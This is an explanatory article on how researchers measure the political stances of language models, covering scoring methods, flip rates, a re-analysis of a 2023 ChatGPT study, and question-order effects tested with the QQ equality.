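# How statement order, formality, negation and translation affect the measured opinions of language models

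## How a language model's opinions are measured and why the wording is tested

A large language model is a program that continues text. It computes how likely each possible next piece of text is, given the text so far, then adds one piece and repeats the process. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models. Because people now use chatbots to read and argue about politics, researchers want to know whether the answers lean politically. They usually borrow a method from survey research, in which they give the model statements from a political questionnaire written for people and score its answers as if a voter had given them.

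A model's *stance* is the position that researchers infer from its answer, which can be for or against the statement or a point on a scale. The term does not imply that the model has convictions. Saying that a model "agrees" with a tax cut means only that the scoring rule counts its output as agreement.

A model's answer depends on everything in its input, including features unrelated to the issue being asked about, such as the order of the statements, the formality of the instruction, whether each statement is phrased positively or negatively, and the language. If the measured stance changes when one of these changes, the result reflects the questionnaire's wording as well as the model. Researchers therefore repeat the questions with a different order, formality, polarity or language. A 2023 study of ChatGPT varied all four.

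### From a statement to a score

Ceron, Falk and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Prompt Brittleness*, assembled a collection of policy proposals for testing language models, including "Organizers of events should be able to request a vaccination certificate upon entry." Huang, Padó and Weeber (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance*, gave models this statement in a prompt (the full text that a model receives). The prompt casts the model as a voter whose only job is to rate policy statements. It then lists the permitted answers, from 1 for "strongly disagree" through 4 for "neutral" to 7 for "strongly agree", and requires a single digit. It ends with the statement and the word "Score:", and the model has to continue from there.

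This is a forced choice, so the model must pick one of the listed answers, and a reply such as "I have no political opinions" does not count.

Huang and colleagues convert the digit *d* that the model writes into a score *s* = (*d* − 4)/3, which runs from −1 to +1 with neutral at zero, so a 6 becomes 0.67. They send the same prompt 30 times and average the replies. If 18 of the replies are sixes, nine are fives and three are fours, the mean digit is 5.5 and the score is 0.5.

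An average of 0.5 counts as a stance only if the replies are not too scattered. To check this, Huang and colleagues draw 30 replies at random from the original 30, with repeats allowed, and average them. They do this 1,000 times. They count the model as for or against only if the range covering 95 percent of those averages is entirely above 0.1 or entirely below -0.1. In the invented example, the range would be roughly 0.42 to 0.58, so the model would count as for.

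A questionnaire has dozens of statements, and the last step combines their scores into a total. How that works depends on the questionnaire.

### The two main questionnaires

A *voting advice application* is a public questionnaire that compares a user's answers with the official positions of parties. The format began in the Netherlands in the 1980s as a paper questionnaire called the StemWijzer. Its German counterpart, the Wahl-O-Mat, presents 38 statements in a fixed order, and users answer "agree", "neutral" or "disagree", or skip the statement. According to Heinrich Heine University Düsseldorf, a group of mostly young people drafts about 100 statements from the parties' election programmes. The party leaderships authorise their own answers, and statements that don't distinguish the parties are removed.

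In the Wahl-O-Mat, run by the German federal agency Bundeszentrale für politische Bildung, a party earns two points for a statement if it and the user give the same answer, one point if exactly one of them is neutral, and none if they are opposed. Users can double the weight of statements they care about. The agency's calculation sheet, *Rechenmodell* (2022), includes an example in which a user skips two statements and doubles seven, so the maximum score is 86 points. One party earns 54 points, a match of 62.8 percent, and another earns 29, a match of 33.7 percent. To test a language model, researchers have it answer the statements as the user.

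Ceron and colleagues took their 239 statements from applications in seven European countries. They prefer this source because a model's answers can be compared with the positions of real parties, so nobody has to decide in advance whether agreeing with a statement is left-wing or right-wing.

The *Political Compass Test* is an online test of 62 statements with four possible answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". It has no neutral option, so respondents must agree or disagree with each statement. The test places them on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian, both running from −10 to +10. Its makers do not publish how the answers are weighted. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, recovered the weights by submitting 372 random sets of answers to the website and fitting a linear model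 to the resulting coordinates. In their reconstruction, 18 statements affect the economic axis, 43 affect the social axis, and one, about free markets and monopolies, affects neither.

Those weights determine how far a model's score moves when a change in wording changes its answer. Switching from one extreme answer to the other on an economic statement shifts the coordinate by 1.11 points on average, compared with 0.47 for a social statement. Three such economic switches in the same direction would move a model more than three points along a twenty-point axis. A switched answer has less effect in an unweighted Wahl-O-Mat, where it changes a party's match by at most two points out of 76.

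### Sampled answers and next-token probabilities

A model assigns a probability to every possible next *token* (a word or part of a word), and software then draws one token, such as a digit, from that list. Researchers can let the software draw many times and count the answers, as in the example above, or they can read the *next-token probabilities* directly.

In the simplest case, sampling replies and reading the probabilities directly give the same result. If the model puts a probability of 0.6 on "6", 0.3 on "5" and 0.1 on "4", the expected answer is 0.6 × 6 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.1 × 4 = 5.5, which matches the figure from the 30 replies. Sampling estimates this figure from repeated replies, while the probabilities give it in a single pass. A setting called *temperature* can make the two results differ. It rescales the probabilities before each draw, and values below 1 favour the most likely answer,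 so samples taken at the 0.8 that Huang and colleagues use will cluster a little more than the raw probabilities suggest.

Reading probabilities has a cost that is easy to overlook. Debevc and colleagues take the model's raw scores for the four valid answers only, and turn them into probabilities that sum to one:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

Here *z*ᵢ is the raw score of answer *i*, and the sum runs over only the valid answers, so the calculation ignores anything else the model might have written. If 95 percent of the probability were on the opening word of a refusal, the calculation would rescale the remaining 5 percent to total 100 percent, and the result would look like an ordinary set of opinions.

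*Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025), which compares these methods for a different purpose, simulating human respondents, describes further problems. Many commercial providers return probabilities for only the most likely tokens (OpenAI's interface returns 20), so a listed answer can have no reported probability. And a model that tends to begin with "My answer is" puts its probability on "My", which reveals little about the answer that would follow. One remedy is to supply those opening words and read the probabilities after them. Another is to stop using probabilities and have the software block every output except the valid answers.

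Researchers can also let the model write freely and classify the text afterwards. Ceron and colleagues search each reply for the first answer label, such as "favorable", and reverse the stance if "not" precedes it. In *Whose Side Are You On?*, Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026) have models reply to politicians' social media posts, then use a separate model to label each reply as support, opposition, neutral or uncertain. This is closer to how people use chatbots, but any classifier error is recorded as the model's stance. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) uses a less direct method, in which the model states its own percentages for the listed answers. These percentages are also generated text and may not match the probabilities the model actually assigns to the answers.

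### Why a second run can give a different answer

Random sampling explains most of the variation between runs. A model with a 0.6 probability of answering "6" will give another answer to the same prompt about four times in ten.

The same prompt can produce different answers even at temperature zero, when the software always takes the most likely token. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical essay by an AI company, traces the cause to the way servers handle many users at once. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition affects the result. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server groups incoming requests into batches, and the batch size, which depends on how busy the server is, affects the order in which it adds numbers. The resulting differences are normally tiny,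 but they can change the answer when "agree" and "disagree" are almost tied.

Even with randomness switched off, some answers may change between two identical runs on a hosted model. Researchers have to account for this before attributing a change in answers to a change in wording.

### What each change of wording should do

In a robustness check, researchers make a deliberate change to how they ask, called a *perturbation*, after predicting what should happen to the model's stance if it depends only on what the statement proposes. Ceron and colleagues set up their checks this way, as tests that a model passes or fails on each statement.

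A *meaning-preserving change* should leave the model's answer the same. Whether organisers should be able to ask for a certificate does not depend on whether the question comes third or thirtieth, whether the instruction includes "please", or whether the statement is in English or German. A *meaning-reversing change* should reverse the stance. On the seven-point scale, an answer *d* should become 8 − *d*, so a 6 becomes a 2. The change can add an explicit "not", which makes a *negated statement*, or replace a word, which makes a *semantic opposite*.

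Here are six versions of the vaccination statement, with invented answers from two models. The wording of the last two comes from Ceron and colleagues' collection, as quoted by Huang and colleagues.

| Version | What the model receives | Expected stance | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Organizers of events should be able to request a vaccination certificate upon entry. | (starting point) | 6 | 6 |
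| Reordered | The same sentence, thirtieth in the list instead of third | For | 6 | 6 |
| Polite | The same sentence, after "Could you please tell me how far you agree?" | For | 6 | 6 |
| Translated | Veranstalter sollten am Einlass einen Impfnachweis verlangen dürfen. | For | 5 | 6 |
| Negated | Organizers of events should not be able to request a vaccination certificate upon entry. | Against | 2 | 6 |
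| Semantic opposite | Organizers of events should be unable to request a vaccination certificate upon entry. | Against | 2 | 6 |

Model A passes. Its answer in German is one step weaker but still in favour. Model B fails both reversals. It agrees that organisers should be able to ask for vaccination certificates and also agrees that they should not, which is inconsistent. Survey researchers call this tendency to agree with any statement *acquiescence*. In the first four rows, model B's answers are steadier than model A's, and a check that used only meaning-preserving changes would have given it a perfect score.

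A model that answered 4 (neutral) throughout would pass every test, because the opposite of a neutral answer is also neutral. The perturbation itself sometimes causes a failure. If the translator had written "müssen" (have to) instead of "dürfen" (be allowed to), the German sentence would propose an obligation to check certificates, and a model that changed its stance would be responding correctly.

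### Flip rate and repeat baseline

The *flip rate* is the share of a questionnaire's statement pairs, each made up of an original and its changed version, on which the model's two stances don't relate as expected. A translated pair counts as a flip if the stances differ, and a negated pair counts as one if they are the same. A model that agrees with everything therefore has a flip rate of zero on translation and 100 percent on negation, while one that agrees or disagrees at random with equal probability has a rate near 50 percent on both.

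A flip rate means little until one knows how often the answers change when the prompts stay the same. Suppose a researcher asks a model about 100 statements in English and then in German, and 12 stances differ, a flip rate of 12 percent. The researcher then reruns the English prompts unchanged, and 10 stances differ from the first run. This 10 percent is the *repeat baseline*, and it shows that translation changed the answers little more than chance did. If only one stance had changed on the rerun, the same 12 percent would point to the language. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, make a similar comparison in their study of pushback, where a user disputes an answer that the model has already given. They replay each exchange without the user's objection and compare the flips in the two versions.

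Two flip rates can also differ because the researchers counted different pairs. Huang and colleagues leave out every pair in which either version lacks a clear stance. If this excludes 40 of 100 pairs and six of the remaining 60 flip, the rate is 10 percent, though only 6 percent of all pairs flipped. The rate therefore misses any shift from agreement to neutrality when the wording changes. It also does not show the direction of the flips. Twelve flips that all favour the same party will change a model's total score, while six in each direction may leave it unchanged.

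Low flip rates, relative to the repeat baseline, are evidence of *reliability*, which means that the measurement gives the same result when only irrelevant things change. *Validity* means that it captures what researchers say it captures, in this case a political position. A measurement can be reliable without being valid. Debevc and colleagues point out that uniform guessing on the Political Compass Test gives an expected position at the exact centre, so a model's average over many runs could stay there without the model being centrist in any useful sense.

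## The 2023 ChatGPT study that used all four checks

Five weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, three researchers at German business schools posted *The political ideology of conversational AI* (Hartmann, Schwenzow and Witte, 2023). They concluded that ChatGPT leaned towards environmentalist, left-wing and libertarian positions, and estimated that it would most likely have voted for the Greens in the 2021 elections in Germany and the Netherlands. They reported that the result held when they negated the statements, reversed their order, made the prompts more polite or changed the language. OpenAI has since replaced that model, but the paper contains enough data to check the claim about wording.

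### Three experiments and 130 statements

Hartmann and colleagues preregistered all three experiments, filing their plans before they collected the data. The main experiment used the 38 Wahl-O-Mat statements for the 2021 German election. The researchers entered ChatGPT's answers into the Wahl-O-Mat and recorded how well they matched six parties. The Greens came first with 72.4 percent, the Socialists (Die Linke) second with 67.1 and the Nationalists (AfD) last with 38.2. The appendix lists all 38 answers, and scoring them by hand with the official formula gives the same percentages.

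For the 2021 Dutch election, they used 30 statements from the StemWijzer. The Greens again came first, but with only 47 percent, followed by the Socialists and the Social Democrats with 40 percent each. Much of the difference from the German figures comes from the scoring. The Dutch percentages are shares of identical answers (14 of 30 for the Greens), so a neutral answer counts as a mismatch with any party that took a side, and ChatGPT was neutral on 11 statements. The German formula would give the Greens 63 percent for the same answers.

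The last experiment used the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test and put ChatGPT in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024), which reviewed a dozen studies that gave this test to language models, gives ChatGPT's position as about −7 on the economic axis and −5 on the social one.

In their abstract, Hartmann and colleagues describe all this as prompting ChatGPT with 630 political statements. That figure counts the same statements several times:

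(38 × 6) + 30 + (62 × 6) = 228 + 30 + 372 = 630

The researchers put the 38 German and 62 Political Compass statements through six runs each, a main run and five checks. They put the 30 Dutch statements through a single run with no checks. This makes 130 distinct statements and 630 entries, all typed by hand into the ChatGPT website. The larger number fairly describes how much the researchers typed, but it doesn't measure how many political questions they covered or how often they repeated each condition.

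One of Hartmann and colleagues' comparisons with real voters needs similar care, because most of the gap it shows for the Socialists comes from how they converted the German scores into something like vote shares. They divided each party's match by the sum of all six matches, which gives the Socialists 67.1 / 352.8, or 19.0 percent. That is 13.7 points above the party's rescaled election result. But a respondent who matched all six parties equally well would give each of them 16.7 percent, which is already 11.4 points above the Socialists' result.

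### The prompts

Hartmann and colleagues print one example prompt for each condition, all taken from the Political Compass Test. The example statement is about whom economic globalisation should serve if it is inevitable.

| Condition | Instruction | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| Main run | You can only answer with (the four answers) in the following: | … should primarily serve humanity rather than the interests of trans-national corporations. |
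| Repeat | As in the main run | As in the main run, in the same sequence |
| Reverse order | As in the main run | Same wording, starting with statement 62 and ending with statement 1 |
| Formality | Please respond to the follwing statement using only (the four answers). Thank you: | As in the main run |
| Negation | As in the main run | … should primarily serve trans-national corporations rather than humanity. |
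| Translation | En las siguientes preguntas sólo puede responder con (the four answers in Spanish): | … debe servir principalmente a la humanidad y no a los intereses … |

The repeat and the reversed order each test one thing, but the polite prompt changes several things at once. Hartmann and colleagues describe it as adding "please respond" and "thank you" to the original, but the printed version also replaces "You can only answer with" with "using only" and contains a spelling mistake. If the answers had changed a lot, it would have been impossible to tell whether the courtesy, the new instruction or the spelling mistake was responsible.

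The negation example in the appendix contains no "not". It swaps "humanity" and "trans-national corporations", although the researchers say in their methods text that they added a negation word to every statement, as in "Governments should not penalise businesses that mislead the public". The swap produces a semantic opposite rather than a negated statement, and models can treat the two differently. It isn't a strict opposite either, because someone who thinks globalisation should serve both equally, or neither, can consistently disagree with both versions.

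The Spanish translation is slightly stronger than the English, because "debe" is nearer to "must" than to "should" and "y no" (and not) is firmer than "rather than". A larger limitation is that the study compares the English statements only with Spanish translations, although its abstract also lists German and Dutch.

The prompts allowed only the listed answers, but ChatGPT often added reasons for its choice. Its replies to the German and Dutch statements averaged 81 words.

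### The party scores

The table below shows the published German scores. We calculated the last column, which is the absolute difference between each party's score and its score in the main run, averaged over the six parties.

| Condition | Socialists | Social Democrats | Greens | Liberals | Conservatives | Nationalists | Mean change (our calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main run | 67.1% | 64.5% | 72.4% | 55.3% | 55.3% | 38.2% | – |
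| Repeat | 63.2% | 57.9% | 65.8% | 51.3% | 56.6% | 44.7% | 4.8 points |
| Reverse order | 71.1% | 60.5% | 71.1% | 51.3% | 51.3% | 36.8% | 3.1 points |
| Formality | 73.7% | 65.8% | 78.9% | 51.3% | 48.7% | 31.6% | 5.3 points |
| Negation | 75.0% | 64.5% | 75.0% | 47.4% | 47.4% | 38.2% | 4.4 points |
| Translation | 71.1% | 65.8% | 71.1% | 51.3% | 56.6% | 39.5% | 2.2 points |

The top and bottom of the ranking are stable. The Greens come first or joint first in every row, the three left-leaning parties always take the first three places, and the Nationalists always come last, at least 21 points behind the Greens. It is much less certain that ChatGPT was closer to the Greens than to the Socialists. The two parties tie in three of the five checks (Hartmann and colleagues count two ties in their text, but the table has three), and the Greens never lead by more than about five points.

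Five percentage points is a small difference in this questionnaire. Fully switching one answer can move a party's match by two of the 76 points, or 2.6 percentage points, so the Greens' largest lead over the Socialists is equivalent to switching the answers to two statements.

When the researchers repeated the run with the same prompts in the same sequence, the Greens' score fell from 72.4 to 65.8 percent and the Nationalists' rose from 38.2 to 44.7. The polite prompts raised the Greens' score to 78.9 percent, 6.5 points above the first run. That increase may not be an effect of politeness, since repeating the original prompts shifted the same score by 6.6 points in the other direction.

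On average, too, reversing the order of the statements, negating them or translating them changed the scores less than repeating them did. Varying their formality changed the scores more, but by less than half a point.

The Liberals are an even clearer case. They score 55.3 percent in the main run and lower in all five checks, with exactly 51.3 in four of them. A reader who compared the main run with only the polite run or only the Spanish run would conclude that politeness or Spanish lowered the Liberals' score by four points, but their score was also four points lower in the exact repeat. Most likely, the main run happened to come out high for the Liberals, which affects every comparison in the table because they all start from that run.

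Wording may still have had an effect. The repeat baseline rests on a single pair of runs, and another repeat might have differed from the main run by two points on average, or by eight. Distinguishing an effect of four or five points from ordinary variation between runs would take many runs of each version, and the study has only one per condition. The data are better evidence of the overall lean. If one treats all six runs as repeats of each other, as Hartmann and colleagues did for the error bars in their chart, the Greens average 72.4 percent with a standard deviation of 4.4 points, and the Nationalists average 38.2 percent with a standard deviation of 4.2 points. The polite run's 78.9 percent is about one and a half standard deviations above the Greens' average, which is unremarkable for the highest of six runs. The 34-point gap between the two parties is far too large for noise of that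 size to explain.

### Agreeing with everything, and changes that cancel

A single run can still answer a question when the effect is large enough. ChatGPT agreed with 20 of the 38 German statements, disagreed with five and was neutral on 13, so it may have just been agreeable. The Greens agree with 23, and a respondent who agreed with all 38 would match them at 63.2 percent, which is not far from the 65.8 percent in ChatGPT's repeat run.

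The negation run distinguishes the two explanations. If a model agreed with every negated statement as well as every original one, reversing its negated answers for scoring would make it count as opposing everything, and its match with the Greens would drop 26 points to 36.8 percent. That drop would have been visible despite the variation in this table, but ChatGPT's match in the negation run was 75.0 percent. Acquiescence therefore cannot be the main source of the Greens' score, provided that Hartmann and colleagues reversed the answers, a step they do not describe.

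The party scores are much less informative about individual answers. In the main run, ChatGPT agreed that air traffic should be taxed more heavily and that Germany should completely abolish its solidarity surcharge (a supplement to income tax). The three left-leaning parties support the first statement and oppose the second, and the other three do the opposite. If ChatGPT had switched to "disagree" on both in a later run, all six party scores would have stayed the same.

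A change in the scores therefore shows only the minimum number of answers that changed. The Greens lost five of their 55 points in the repeat run, and since one answer can lower a party's score by at most two points, at least three answers must have changed, and possibly many more. The appendix lists individual answers only for the main runs, so readers can't calculate a flip rate for any of the five conditions. The small average change for Spanish could mean that ChatGPT answered nearly every statement as before, or that it changed a dozen answers whose effects mostly cancelled out.

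### How others read the result, and what repeated runs found

The study was careful for its time. It was the earliest of the 12 studies in the review by Röttger and colleagues, and one of only three that tested robustness in any way beyond repeating the same prompts. Rutinowski, Franke and colleagues (2024), in *The Self-Perception and Political Biases of ChatGPT*, complained that most early researchers had given each test only once. Hartmann and colleagues included an exact repeat and printed its scores beside the others, even though those scores make their robustness claim harder to interpret.

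Others repeated the claim without that qualification. *Personality testing of Large Language Models* (2023) cites the study as evidence that ChatGPT's attitudes were stable across changes of language, formality and order. A background paper for the German parliament also cited the study while it was still a working paper, according to TUM School of Management's *Artificial intelligence has an opinion* (2023). Röttger and colleagues were more guarded, noting that ChatGPT stayed in the same quarter of the Political Compass in all the variants but appeared "substantially more centrist" when the statements were negated. Both descriptions fit the charts, but there was only one negated run, so neither can establish how much of the movement came from negation.

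Researchers who repeated their tests soon confirmed the general lean. Rutinowski and colleagues gave the March 2023 version of ChatGPT the Political Compass Test ten times, each time in a new chat. All ten results were left-libertarian, with average scores of −6.5 and −6.0 on the test's two axes and standard deviations of 0.95 and 0.73. Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rodrigues (2023), in *More human than human*, collected 100 rounds of answers, shuffling the statements each time. Shuffling averages out the effect of order instead of measuring it, but the repetition keeps a single unusual run from determining the result.

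Scores still varied between runs in a newer model. In *A Cautionary Tale About “Neutrally” Informative AI Tools*, Dormuth, Franke and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o the 2025 Wahl-O-Mat five times. The standard deviation was 1.7 points for the Social Democrats, but 10.2 for the Conservatives and 11.8 for the Left Party. They also asked the model which statements should count double, which probably added to the spread. Even so, if scores vary that much, two runs could easily differ by more than any change in the 2023 table.

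Translation produced the smallest average change in 2023, but later studies have made robustness to translation one of the harder claims to defend. Kurtulus and Kruspe, in *Political Bias in Large Language Models* (December 2025), ran each statement of the 2025 Wahl-O-Mat 100 times in German and in English. For a later version of GPT-3.5, 58 percent of answers matched those of the Greens in English and 84 percent in German. Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri, in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), gave the Political Compass Test to five models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, four times each in English, Spanish and French. On each axis, four or five of the ten pairwise rankings of the models reversed between English and Spanish or French, though some of those reversals involved models with nearly equal scores.

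## The order of the statements and the influence of earlier answers

The order of the statements can affect a model's answer only if the model's input includes the earlier statements. If researchers present every statement in one conversation, the chat software resends the whole exchange each time, so the input for the thirtieth statement includes the previous 29 statements and the model's answers to them. If they start a new conversation for each statement, the input contains only the instruction and that statement.

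Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *CAPE*, compared the two arrangements on personality tests. They write the shared conversation as

*r*ₜ = *f*(*q*ₜ, *H*ₜ₋₁)

where *q*ₜ is the current question, *r*ₜ is the answer, and *H*ₜ₋₁ is the history, a list of all earlier questions with their answers. In separate conversations the history is empty, so the answer depends on *q*ₜ alone and a new order changes none of the prompts. A researcher who reverses the statements but asks each one in a new conversation has simply repeated the first run, and any difference between the two is random variation.

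| Design | What comes before a given statement | What the design can show |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed order, one conversation | The same statements every time | Variation between runs, but nothing about order |
| Fixed order, then reversed order | One set of statements, then all the others | Whether two particular orders give different answers |
| New random order in each run | A different set every time | The average answer across orders and, if researchers record each order, how much order matters |
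| New conversation for each statement | Nothing | The answer without any influence from other statements |
| Several statements in one prompt | The whole list, plus the answers already written | The answer in the company of those particular statements |

If one prompt lists ten statements, the model receives all ten before it writes anything, so even its first answer can depend on the tenth statement. In a conversation that presents the statements one at a time, each answer can depend only on the current statement and what came before it.

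### How a model's earlier answers affect its later ones

Sandhan and colleagues gave seven models from 2023 and 2024 a questionnaire of 120 short self-descriptions, such as "Love to daydream", with five possible answers from "very accurate" to "very inaccurate". They presented the self-descriptions both in separate conversations and together in a single one.

Most models were more consistent in a single conversation than in separate ones. When the researchers tried three wordings of every item, GPT-4-Turbo gave all three the same score on 54 percent of items in separate conversations and on 85 percent in a single conversation. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the figure on this test fell from 72 percent in separate conversations to 60 percent in a single one.

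Sandhan and colleagues attribute the general gain to in-context learning, the tendency of language models to continue a pattern set by examples in their input. They also ran GPT-3.5-Turbo with only its most recent answers in the history. The more answers they kept, the closer the results came to those with the full history.

Some of the stability that a check finds in a shared conversation may therefore come from the model continuing its own pattern. The same model could look less stable if it received each statement separately. The answers in a shared conversation were more consistent, but they also gave both GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo clearly different personality profiles than the answers to separate statements did.

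To test the influence of earlier answers directly, the researchers falsified the history so that the model appeared to have chosen the middle option, "neither accurate nor inaccurate", for every previous item. The models normally chose this option only two or three times in 120 items. With the falsified history, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo chose it about 30 to 35 times, and Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B chose it every time.

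An ordinary questionnaire would not produce such a uniform history of answers, but a political one could produce a milder version. If the order happens to put several statements on which the model is neutral first, a model that copies its earlier answers may stay neutral on later statements where it would otherwise have taken a side.

### Several statements in one prompt

Separate prompts avoid this problem but cost more, because each one repeats the same instructions. *SCBO* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) considers using models to predict every answer in the World Values Survey, an international survey of social attitudes. One prompt per answer would require about 25 million prompts, at an estimated cost of at least $11,126 with GPT-6 Astra or $58,552 with Claude Fable 5.

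One study tested asking questions in batches as a cheaper alternative to asking them one at a time. The models had to predict how a particular person had answered a survey, given that person's demographic profile and some of their other answers. The researchers ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Qwen3.7-Max and GPT-4.1 on four surveys with three amounts of background information, 48 combinations in all. Batching improved accuracy in 46 of them and shortened the prompts by an average of about 58 percent per question. With the least background information, GPT-4.1's accuracy on the World Values Survey rose from 49.1 to 53.0 percent.

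Accuracy fell most when the researchers grouped questions into batches at random instead of by topic. It also fell when they kept the topics together but shuffled the questions and background answers within each prompt. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did best with roughly 8 to 16 questions per batch, and accuracy levelled off or slipped in very large batches. Some of the improvement from batching came from the larger pool of background answers that the questions shared, not from the model seeing its own earlier answers.

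Letting one answer influence the next helps when the aim is to predict a real person's opinions, because someone's view of religion is evidence about their view of same-sex marriage. In a study of the model's own stance, there is no true answer to predict, and the same influence makes the score for one statement partly reflect the statements around it.

### How question order changed people's answers

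Survey researchers knew about order effects long before language models existed. In September 1997, the polling company Gallup asked 1,002 Americans whether President Bill Clinton was honest and trustworthy, and whether Vice President Al Gore was. Half heard the Clinton question first and half the Gore question first. *A Quantum Question Order Model Supported by Empirical Tests* (Wang and Busemeyer, 2013) reports that when the Clinton question came first, 50 percent said yes about Clinton and 60 percent about Gore. When the Gore question came first, 57 percent said yes about Clinton and 68 percent about Gore. Gore's lead was therefore 18 points among answers to the first question, but only three points among answers to the second.

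Wang and Busemeyer predicted that one quantity would stay the same in both orders, namely the chance that a person gives different answers to the two questions. For any two yes-or-no questions A and B, they predicted:

*p*(A yes, then B no) + *p*(A no, then B yes) = *p*(B yes, then A no) + *p*(B no, then A yes)

They call this the *QQ equality*, short for "quantum question", and derived it from a model that uses the mathematics of quantum measurement. In this model, answering one question changes the state of belief that produces the next answer. The model doesn't require the brain to be a quantum computer.

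The Gallup data fit the prediction closely. Among people who answered yes or no to both questions, the share who gave different answers was 0.0447 + 0.1767 = 0.221 with Clinton first and 0.1991 + 0.0255 = 0.225 with Gore first. The order mainly changed how many people said yes twice and how many said no twice. The share who said yes about both men was 49 percent with Clinton first and 56 percent with Gore first, while the share who said no about both was 29 percent and 21 percent. The equality can therefore hold even when order has a large effect on the answers.

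Wang, Solloway and colleagues (2014), in *Context Effects Produced by Question Orders Reveal Quantum Nature of Human Judgments*, found strong support for the equality in a much larger collection of surveys. The equality applies only when nothing except the first answer changes the context for the second. Inside Science reported that it failed, as the researchers had predicted, in a survey with a third question between the two. Most pairs of statements in a long questionnaire have others between them, so the equality is little help in predicting the effect of reversing the whole list.

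### Why repeating the first answer is not enough

The Clinton–Gore result has a simpler possible explanation, which is that some people just repeat their first answer. Suppose they do so with probability *r*, and otherwise answer the second question as if it had come first. The share saying yes to the second question is then

*r* × (first-position share for the other question) + (1 − *r*) × (first-position share for this question)

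With *r* = 0.4, the formula gives 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 68 = 60.8 percent for Gore and 0.4 × 68 + 0.6 × 50 = 57.2 percent for Clinton. The poll found 60 percent for Gore and 57 percent for Clinton.

*Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (Kang, 2026) proves that this account also satisfies the QQ equality. If *a* and *b* are the first-position shares, the chance of differing answers is (1 − *r*) × [*a*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *a*)*b*], and swapping *a* and *b* doesn't change it. Data that satisfy the equality therefore don't show that the quantum model is right.

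However, the repetition formula overestimates how often people give differing answers. With *r* = 0.4 and the published shares, it predicts a chance of 0.6 × (0.50 × 0.32 + 0.50 × 0.68) = 0.30, compared with about 0.22 in the poll. One likely reason is that the formula treats people who don't repeat themselves as having unrelated opinions of the two men, whereas someone who trusts a president is more likely to trust the vice-president too.

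Other polls are a larger problem for the repetition explanation. Repetition always pulls the two shares towards each other, by an amount proportional to the gap between them, but the four Gallup polls that Wang and Busemeyer analyse show four different patterns. The table includes only people who gave one of the two answers, so its Clinton–Gore figures differ from those above.

| Poll | Share saying yes, first → second position | Chance of differing answers in the two orders |
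|---|---|---|
| Honest and trustworthy, 1997 | Clinton 53% → 59%, Gore 76% → 67% | 0.221 and 0.225 |
| Honest and trustworthy, 1995 | Newt Gingrich 48% → 41%, Bob Dole 69% → 71% | 0.403 and 0.406 |
| Many or almost all dislike the other race, 1996 | White people 42% → 54%, black people 46% → 56% | 0.179 and 0.198 |
| Eligible for baseball's Hall of Fame, 1999 | Pete Rose 66% → 54%, Joe Jackson 48% → 36% | 0.342 and 0.191 |

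Repetition predicts the directions of the changes only in the first poll. In the others, the shares for Gingrich and Dole moved further apart, both shares in the 1996 poll rose, and both shares in the baseball poll fell. The baseball poll also breaks the QQ equality. Wang and Busemeyer expected this because the interviewers gave background information about each player before asking about him.

The pattern extends well beyond these four polls. Kang reports that Wang and colleagues tested 72 datasets and found almost no correlation (0.04) between the order effects that a repetition model predicted and the real ones. In response, *Classic-Probability Accounts Of Mirrored (Quantum-Like) Order Effects In Human Judgments* defends the idea with a more elaborate class of repetition models.

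### A test on a model with near-certain answers

Language models can also copy their earlier answers, as the falsified histories showed, so their order effects may resemble people's. In July 2026, Kang tested the QQ equality on Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small model that anyone can download. Of the 18 question pairs in the test, ten came from old surveys, three repeated survey questions with the names changed (to detect memorised results), and five were new.

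Kang read the next-token probabilities instead of sampling answers. For each pair of questions, Kang asked question A and recorded the probability of each answer, then made two copies of the conversation, one for each possible answer to A, and asked question B in both. Suppose the model says yes to A with probability 0.7, and then yes to B with probability 0.8 after a yes to A and 0.4 after a no. The probability that the two answers differ is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.26. Kang then did the same with B first and compared the two probabilities.

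The software passed its technical checks, but the model's probabilities hardly varied. In 17 of the 18 pairs, the model gave one answer a probability of over 99 percent in more than half of the recorded results. Kang then asked the model to answer as a survey respondent in the year of the original poll. This was possible for eight pairs, and the model's answers were still nearly certain in seven of them.

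Such answers make the QQ test uninformative because very different models can pass it. One model might say yes to A and no to B in either order. The chance that its answers differ is 1 in both orders, so the equality holds. A second model might give the same answer as the first model to whichever question comes first, then always repeat that answer for the other question. The chance that its answers differ is 0 in both orders, so the equality holds again, even though order completely determines its second answer and has no effect on the first model.

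In a human survey, the two probabilities can take any value between 0 and 1, so a match as close as 0.221 and 0.225 is hard to attribute to coincidence. When a language model answers with near certainty, each probability is usually close to 0 or 1, so the two will often match regardless of what produced them.

Kang counted five passes and 13 failures. In one of the passes, the order of the questions changed the probability of a yes to each question by 39 percentage points. Swapping the letters A and B that stood for the answers also changed the verdict on four of the 13 pairs that used them.

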